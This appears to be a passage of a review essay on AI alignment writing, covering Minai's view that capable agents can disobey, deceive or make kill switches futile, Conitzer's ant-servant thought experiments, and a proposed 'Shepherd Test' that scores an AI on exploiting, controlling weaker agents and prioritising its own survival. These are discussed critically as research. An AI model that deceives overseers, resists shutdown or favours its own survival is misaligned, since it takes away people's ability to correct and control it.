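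Minai argues that usefulness and safety conflict in AI agents. A robot working in a nursing home will meet situations nobody described to it, so it needs to form and adapt its own plans and keep learning. Those abilities also allow it to disobey or deceive, and continued learning might undo the good behaviour its makers trained into it. Minai would teach agents values in stages from the beginning, as people teach children, instead of correcting a finished system. He also suggests making agents more like animals, so that people can understand them better.

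This is a sensible warning against promises of perfect control, but the conflict may be less severe than Minai thinks. He says, without showing it, that even a robot waiter would need every ability on a long list, including motives of its own. An organisation might instead prefer several narrower machines that ask for help. He also calls "kill switches" futile because he expects future agents to be independent and constantly learning. They may be futile for the agents he imagines, but not necessarily for a system that depends on a company's computers.

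"Almost always acceptable" can also permit a lot of harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 99.9% are acceptable, about one a day is not. Minai's definition doesn't distinguish between a rude reply and a fatal dose of medicine, so a supervisor would need separate limits for the worst outcomes. He compares the standard to what we expect of trained animals, but an automated agent, unlike a trained dog, could copy itself or work in a thousand nursing homes at once.

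### Ants in charge of people

The animal comparisons discussed earlier put a person in the position of rider or shepherd. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* reverses the roles, using invented memoirs of people who faithfully serve ants to explore what it would be like for us to direct AI as far above us as we are above ants. Conitzer assumes that these people want to obey, so the stories examine whether obedience would be enough.

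In the first case, people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. They never study disease, because ants have no idea of it, so people can't help when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second case, people can act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants can't discover what has gone wrong, because they can't understand what a farm is.

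Further restrictions prevent some of these problems but cause others. People who are allowed to study freely but do only their usual tasks identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. People who are allowed only to give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. People limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. In each case they stay within their limits but fail at the job, like the robot that waits outside a narrow corridor.

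The last two stories allow more freedom. In one, people may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would be very different from real ants.

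The stories make a good case that a supervisor can fail even with a perfectly obedient machine, if she can't imagine the best options. They don't show that we will ever be in this position. People can learn new concepts, ask questions and notice that they don't understand something, while these ants can't. Conitzer acknowledges that AI might not go that far beyond us, or might surpass us only in certain abilities, and that many current alignment methods may suit such systems. He thinks researchers should say which kind of system they have in mind. He also leaves open whether some form of alignment could avoid all seven outcomes.

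### The machine as shepherd

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) puts the AI in the role of shepherd. Its proposed "Shepherd Test" examines whether an AI cares for weaker agents, controls them, is willing to use them for its own purposes, and can justify this morally. The test includes these features because people show all of them towards animals.

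In one example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot receives rewards only for how well the household runs. It might rescue the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save electricity. Researchers would watch what the household robot did and ask it to explain its actions.

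The formal version of the test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1, none of which measures moral justification. To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 for using weaker agents, controlling them and giving priority to its own survival, and its score for care must fall within a middle range. A robot that scores 0.9 on each of the first three and 0.5 on care could pass. A robot with the same care score but 0.1 on each of the others would fail because it exploits others too little.

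Bouneffouf and colleagues nevertheless say that an AI that passed would recognise the danger of domesticating people and avoid it. The formula doesn't require this, and three of the four scores seem to suggest the opposite. They also describe the threshold as potentially dangerous, and the test makes more sense as a warning than as a qualification. Their suggestion of "Shepherd-compliant certification" might encourage regulators to use the test to certify systems as safe. Regulators who did so could approve the systems most inclined to dominate.

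Bouneffouf and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the scores would be consistent from one setting to another. Watching how an AI treats weaker machines could still be useful, since people could do this before giving it any power over themselves. But they would have to assume that it would treat people similarly. The researchers' own model gives a reason to doubt that, because people care for their pets and eat other animals.
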